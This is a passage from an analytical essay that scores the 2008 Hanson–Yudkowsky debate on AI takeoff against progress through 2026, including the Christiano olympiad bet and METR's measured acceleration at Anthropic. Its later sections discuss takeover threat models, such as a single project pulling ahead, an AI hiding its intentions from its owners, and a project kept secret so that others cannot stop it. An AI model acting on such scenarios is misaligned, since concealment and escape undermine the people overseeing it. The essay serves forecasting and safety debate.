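| Range of possible times | How probability is spread | Chance of a week to a century |
|---|---|---|
| Planck time to the age of the universe | Equal weight per factor of ten | 6% |
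| One step of a 2-gigahertz processor to the age of the universe | Equal weight per factor of ten | 14% |
| One second to 1,000 years | Equal weight per factor of ten | 35% |
| One day to 1,000 years | Equal weight per factor of ten | 67% |
| Zero to 200 years | Equal weight per year | 50% |

Optimization power has the same difficulty, since its value depends on the baseline distribution. The way a lottery machine draws balls justifies treating all combinations as equally likely, but nothing comparable justifies spreading probability evenly over times from the Planck time upward. No AI could redesign itself within a single processor step, and if it needs to run long experiments or build hardware, very short times are unlikely too. Choosing a sensible distribution therefore requires the causal knowledge that an antiprediction was supposed to do without.

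Carl Shulman made a similar point about aliens in the comments. He argued that a trait useful in many environments should evolve often, so humans' sense of humor is some evidence that other minds have one too. Another reader replied that humor solves problems only for certain kinds of minds, such as social ones. Both were now arguing about causes instead of relying on an even spread.

Yudkowsky called this version of the argument about timescales "pretty naive". He was more comfortable with an antiprediction when several simple arguments supported it and any one of them would be enough. He gave three for rapid self-improvement: computers might do the research that improves computers, a small change in brain design separates humans from chimpanzees, and an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much hardware. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of being sufficient, there would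 be a 66 percent chance that at least one was. But the arguments aren't independent, since a need for slow experiments could weaken both the first and the third.

One reader objected that Yudkowsky repeatedly showed that a sudden takeoff was possible but wrote as if it were inevitable. The reader also thought AI could reach the level of a human genius at a human pace, even if it later became much faster. Spreading probability evenly over timescales doesn't address this possibility, because it treats the whole rise as a single interval.

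## The predictions compared with AI progress since 2008

When the 2008 debate turned to Ray Kurzweil's old forecasts, Hanson said that scoring a forecaster requires the probability given to each prediction and someone else's forecast of the same events. Hanson and Yudkowsky gave few probabilities for their own predictions, but they often made opposing predictions about the same developments, and many of these can now be compared with what happened. The table also shows what each prediction was based on, because a wrong prediction counts against an abstraction only if the abstraction implied it.

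| Prediction | Main basis | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: human-like skill in one field takes a whole mind | His picture of the brain | Mostly right |
| Yudkowsky: AI systems will rarely share what they learn | AI research as it stood in 2008 | Mostly wrong |
| Yudkowsky: building AI takes deep insight into intelligence | His view of how minds work | Mostly wrong |
| Yudkowsky: AI won't pass human level steadily, without an explosion | His account of self-improvement | Undecided |
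| Hanson: AI needs a vast store of human knowledge | Research on innovation | Right, though not in the way he expected |
| Hanson: brain emulations will probably come first | Technology trends and expert opinion | Very probably wrong |
| Hanson: progress takes many small insights | Research on innovation | Mixed |
| Hanson: no single project will get far ahead | Research on innovation | Right so far |

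### Whole minds

Yudkowsky compared the brain to an economy in which specialized parts pass information to one another and human abilities are the finished products. A machine with human-like skill at only one complex job would be like a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He made an exception for programs that beat people by inhuman methods, as Deep Blue did at chess. But he doubted that anyone could build a system that did biology research as people do unless it could also learn many other jobs.

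AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, fits his exception, since it is extremely good at one part of biology and can't do anything else. Language models fit the rule. The Claude models that write most of Anthropic's code can also discuss law or medicine, because the company trains them on text about almost every subject. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that the key to intelligence was many tools that are not fully general. He could reply that a language model contains many such tools, but developers got them by building one general system.

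Yudkowsky's success here doesn't support optimization power as a measure of intelligence. A narrow system and a broad one get the same number of bits if their results are equally improbable, so the measure doesn't imply that skill in one field requires skill in others.

### Sharing what systems learn

Yudkowsky argued that AI systems could not easily share what they learned. If two systems each saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concept of it, they would need a specially designed language to exchange those concepts, even if they ran the same program. Exchange between different programs would be harder still. In 2008, developers could import databases of examples, but nobody sold ready-made learned content. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's improvements would mostly stay inside it, so a single system would benefit from its own compounding gains.

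Hanson replied that academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers try much harder to do so. New technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms (early cars included steam-powered ones) and then converge on a few standards.

AI has largely followed Hanson's pattern. Most leading language models use versions of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Some companies release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and other developers adapt them without repeating that training. Developers also train new models on the answers of older ones. Yudkowsky was right that weights from one design generally don't work in another, but he didn't consider that developers could use one model's ordinary-language text to train another. He had also made an exception for systems that share a design, as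 much of the field now does.

Yudkowsky's prediction didn't follow from his theory of optimization. He extrapolated from how AI researchers worked at the time, and said that anyone who expected this to change would have to argue for it. He criticized others for this kind of extrapolation. Hanson based his prediction on the history of technology, and it was more accurate in this case.

However, leading companies keep their best models' weights secret, and Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment because it could "accelerate other AI developers". If AI becomes the main source of new research methods, this secrecy could help one company keep its gains to itself, as Yudkowsky expected.

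### Knowledge and insight

Near the end of the debate, Hanson suspected that the disagreement was mainly about how much architecture matters, meaning the most important and least modular features of a system. If 20 deep insights each doubled an AI's effectiveness, the total gain would be about a millionfold, which he considered "nowhere near enough" for one project to take over the world. He estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which would take at least 67 such insights. He thought AI mostly needed more content, the many small pieces of knowledge a system uses. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and that a small group of programmers and later a large pool of electronic data could supply the rest.

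Hanson's favorite example was Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat, who also wrote EURISKO. Lenat's staff entered common-sense facts into Cyc by hand. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky considered almost all of that knowledge fake. He suggested replacing every English word in the program with an arbitrary symbol and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before after such a change, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than some simple mathematics.

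The companies behind today's language models trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text rather than starting from Cyc, so the networks learned facts and language together. Hanson was right that AI would need a great deal of human knowledge. He had told Yudkowsky that it would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which is a good description of what this training achieves. But he was wrong about how AI would get that knowledge, having written that "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy".

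Yudkowsky made a larger mistake about method. He listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to run the best neural network algorithms on a supercomputer that performs as many operations per second as the brain. He accepted that two others, copying a brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually, but he didn't say this about neural networks. Yet the neural network proposal is the closest of the five to what companies did.

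His theory of optimization could have led him to a better prediction. He often stressed that natural selection, which has no insight, had produced human minds. Training a neural network is also a search without insight, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors. This search is far faster than evolution. His doubts came from a separate belief that researchers who didn't understand intelligence had no good reason to expect success.

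### Large and small steps

Hanson expected useful AI to require thousands of small insights from a large community. In the 2019 interview, he called innovation "lumpy" if much of it comes from a few large advances, and argued that it mostly isn't. The few papers with very many citations account for a relatively small share of all citations, and he said this pattern is about the same in every academic field. The best available locomotives also improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onward. He accepted that AlphaGo, the Go program, was a lump, but said it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

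Citations are a poor measure of how much an idea improves a system, because a paper that uses a method may cite it once whether the method doubles a model's ability or adds 1 percent. The transformer is a better test than citation counts, and Yudkowsky later listed it among advances that had arrived abruptly. Hanson said his view could change if he saw examples of large innovations that greatly improved a system, or evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

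Developers have also combined the transformer with many smaller improvements and far more computing power. Progress since 2008 has therefore involved at least one large insight as well as the accumulation that Hanson expected. No single project has produced the long series of powerful insights that he thought a sudden takeover would require.

### Emulations and dates

Hanson thought that brain emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, would probably arrive before AI that people designed directly. He expected emulations within two to six decades, between 2028 and 2068, based on technology trends. He accepted the view of most older AI researchers that direct programming would not succeed for many decades. Yudkowsky expected direct design to succeed first. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI companies already use directly built systems for much of their own work.

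Hanson's growth modes don't explain this mistake, because they give a rough date for the next transition without identifying its cause. They also suggested earlier dates than he gave in 2019, when he put human-level AI at least a century away. He based that estimate on experienced researchers' views of how far their fields had come.

His belief in small steps contributed to his confidence. If AI could appear in one leap at any time, and the average wait was two centuries, it would have a 0.5 percent chance of arriving in any given year. If progress instead takes many small steps and researchers know they are only halfway, the chance for the next few years is much lower. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on knowing how much progress remains, and the researchers he trusted were wrong about that.

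### Steady progress up to human level

Yudkowsky described three paths his analysis allowed. In one, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does many tasks well but can't redesign itself, and they improve it smoothly until it reaches average human ability. He thought this unlikely and wrote that it would "count as a hit against me to some degree" if it happened.

Language models took roughly this path. Companies built successively larger models, and the length of software tasks they could complete doubled about every seven months while people still did most of the research. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this counts against him. In 2021, he acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He concluded that reality could be more extreme than his confident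 predictions, not that Hanson had been right. Hanson hadn't expected this progress either, because he thought AI was much further away.

Yudkowsky attributed the surprise to neural networks' ability to memorize shallow patterns from far more data than any animal encounters. He described GPT-3 as less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee, but able to handle a wide range of problems that people can express as text.

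He then separated two claims that his 2008 account had combined. The first was that an AI's performance might rise quickly just because developers use more computing power. The second was that an AI somewhat above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with access to its own source code, would very probably become superintelligent. The investor Jaan Tallinn compared the second process to falling over an edge, and Yudkowsky suggested calling the first a slide. Yudkowsky was confident that a system that slid far enough would fall, but not about how fast it would slide or exactly where the edge was.

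This version is harder to test than the one from 2008. Steady improvement up to human level counted against the earlier account, but it is compatible with a threshold beyond that level. The remaining prediction is that AI can't go well past the best human minds and keep improving smoothly. Recent models outperform nearly everyone on many tasks, but the pace of progress has also increased, so this prediction isn't settled yet.

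During the debate, Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion to take weeks or hours, but he later said that his argument would hold even if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

### The 2021 exchange with Christiano

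The dispute resumed in 2021 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats the 2008 debate as a prelude to this one and describes Hanson as expecting a gradual revolution over decades or centuries. This omits Hanson's forecast of an abrupt jump to an economy that doubles in a week to a month, a change he expected to involve many competitors.

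In a 2018 essay, Christiano suggested world output as a test and predicted that it would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. He reasoned that before any AI with an enormous effect, there would be a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect, so people would see the change coming in the economy.

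Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress in technology doesn't always produce gradual effects. By his rough estimate, chimpanzee brains share at least 95 percent of the human brain's design, but chimpanzees have far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. An hour before the Chicago reactor started, it was nearly able to sustain a reaction but produced hardly any power. He also expected regulation to keep AI from changing the economy much at first. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one faster would save little time when approval takes months. He expected the economy to keep growing at about its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to kill everyone.

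These examples show that small improvements can have sudden effects. Yudkowsky chose them for that reason, so they don't show how often this happens. He said he had trouble thinking of a clear case in which 95 percent of a technology produced at least 10 percent of the effect. Language models have since provided some. Models that could do only short programming tasks attracted many customers before longer tasks became possible, and the revenue helped pay for their successors. This favors Christiano so far, though Yudkowsky's main claim is about an AI that crosses a threshold, and ordinary products may not have reached it.

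The 2008 debate had already exposed a weakness in Christiano's test, because Yudkowsky denied then that output measures optimization. He forecasts that nothing unusual will happen to output until the end, so every year of ordinary growth fits both his forecast and the early part of Christiano's. Yudkowsky named outcomes that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of world output and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano offered to bet on fast growth but noted that Yudkowsky could collect only shortly before the end of the world.

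### The mathematics olympiad bet

They did agree on one question that would be settled sooner, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's first reaction was to give success in 2024 about a 1 percent chance. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he settled on 8 percent for a gold medal in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms and what Christiano would conclude from each result.

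If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given that result twice Christiano's probability. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

One bit only doubles the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view, so a person who had thought Christiano's general view ten times as likely to be right as Yudkowsky's would now think it five times as likely. Even that update may be too large, since neither man had studied the question for long. One reader who worked in the field believed that most deep learning researchers would have given a probability above 16 percent, and Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet.

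The result is also weak evidence about whether progress is abrupt. Christiano expected smooth progress mainly in areas where many companies invest heavily. Few had invested in proving theorems by computer, and there was no clear trend to extrapolate. An AI had reached the silver-medal standard the year before, a result he had considered much more likely than gold. He had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests. In 2025 both systems solved five of the six problems and missed the sixth, which counted as the hardest under his rules.

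Christiano nevertheless said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to about 50 percent. The increases would be somewhat smaller if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problem. He reasoned that success would show that progress depends more on where companies direct their engineering effort and less on a slow, predictable rise in general ability. Both men described their forecasts as fairly quick judgments, and neither had derived his from optimization power or growth economics.

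### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides more direct evidence about feedback. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free for the work.

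Since October 2025, Anthropic's score on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

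The estimate depends heavily on how analysts handle the tests. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR says the figure may be lower with those models included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. A separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

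The measured acceleration also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. She thinks METR's findings show that the company has already crossed it. But if the fastest earlier rate was 1.2 times the average that METR used, a 1.9-fold acceleration would count as only 1.6-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of July 15 had already passed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that their catastrophic risks were low.

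Even the lower estimates are evidence of a loop in which better AI speeds up the work of improving AI. Engelbart's laboratory never achieved this on a noticeable scale. Anthropic's case is closer to that of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, except that UberTool planned to keep its main improvements to itself. Anthropic sells access to its tools, so its customers, including other AI developers, also benefit.

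Yudkowsky's theory and the economic models in which AI supplies research labor both predict such a loop. They differ on how the pace changes next, which a single increase can't reveal. The table starts from twice the old pace and shows how long it would take to make as much progress as five years at the old pace would bring. The pace changes after each fifth of that progress.

| Pace for each year's worth of progress | Total time |
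|---|---|
| Always 2 times the old pace | 30 months |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, then 6 times | 17 months |
| 2, 4, 8, 16, then 32 times | just under 12 months |

The first case is a one-time gain, and the second is roughly exponential growth, the moderate path that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. In the third, unlimited progress would in theory take exactly 12 months. All three are consistent with the doubling that METR measured. Whether acceleration continues depends on whether r exceeds 1, and estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1.

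METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the first case, but a shortage of computing power could still matter at ten times the old pace even if it doesn't at twice that pace. Mowshowitz notes that the measured speedup is several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027, a detailed 2025 forecast in which AI takes over AI research. Feedback models were therefore a better guide to timing than Hanson's estimate of a century or more. But the people using those models had seen six more years of progress than Hanson had when they made their forecasts.

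### Revenue and output

Hanson's abstractions concern economic output, so the growth of AI companies is relevant to them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Revenue was therefore doubling about every seven months in 2024 and about every four months in early 2026.

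Todd offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to speed up research. OpenAI's revenue had grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. In the illustration below, one company's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and the other's tenfold.

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
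| 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | |
| 1 | 31.5 | 10 | 41.5 | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 210 | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 386 | 1,000 | 1,386 | 6.6-fold |

The two companies' combined revenue grows at an increasing rate even though neither company's own growth rate rises. Hanson's growth modes work the same way. The revenue figures fit his model well, but they also fit Yudkowsky's, since companies spend part of the revenue on computing power for better AI. Choosing between the models would require knowing whether growth slows once the faster-growing company accounts for most of the total.

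Revenue is also an imperfect measure of AI's effect on output. Todd points out that competition from freely available models can keep prices below what AI is worth to customers. Yudkowsky made the same point about competitive industries in 2008.

World output was still growing by only a few percent a year in 2026, but this is not yet evidence against a future growth explosion. If AI accounted for 0.1 percent of the economy and doubled every six months, it would add 0.3 percent to output in the first year, 1.2 percent in the second, and nearly 5 percent in the third. The early figures would fit Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode, Christiano's forecast of a visible speedup, and Yudkowsky's forecast of normal growth followed by catastrophe.

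### One project or many

Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction was that a single project would suddenly leave all others behind. This hasn't happened so far. Two companies reached the gold-medal standard at the same olympiad, and several sell models of broadly similar ability. Hanson expected this pattern as a result of shared standards, information leaks and competition. Yudkowsky can reply that the projects will stay close only until one has an AI that can do all of AI research.

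Hanson restated his position in early 2023, in a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and criticizes. If past trends continued, he expected a transition lasting roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries. The economy might then double every few months or faster, and another jump might follow within a year or two. He still thought AI was the most likely cause, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations", but perhaps in stranger forms.

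Hanson also listed what a sudden takeover would require. One AI project would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and keep rivals from using it. The AI would need its own goals and plans, and would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems as it grew. Its owners would have to miss the danger, either because the AI grew too fast or because it hid its intentions. He thought that if the transition took a decade, there would be plenty of time for the usual testing of large computer systems to reveal such problems.

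A critic challenged the point about coordination, arguing that a large company can't rewrite its employees' minds, while training can adjust every part of a neural network toward a single objective. The objection is reasonable for one network, but a project that runs many AI systems might still have to coordinate them.

Hanson also argued that large parts of the world had grown together in past transitions, whereas a sudden takeover would need one tiny part to overwhelm the rest. A reader replied that each transition had started small, giving rough figures of a few thousand people in East Africa for the first humans, at most a million in Mesopotamia for farming, and a few million in Britain for industry. These figures weaken Hanson's claim about how transitions begin, but they don't refute his observation that farming and industry spread to many other groups, while the first humans displaced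 their relatives almost completely.

In the same post, Hanson called the chatbots of the time "especially unlike the systems of concern", because they weren't broadly capable agents that could improve themselves. That difference is now much smaller, since Anthropic's models write most of the company's code and probably account for most of its recent acceleration. Hanson's prediction that no project will pull far ahead has held, but people were still directing the research, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens after they stop.
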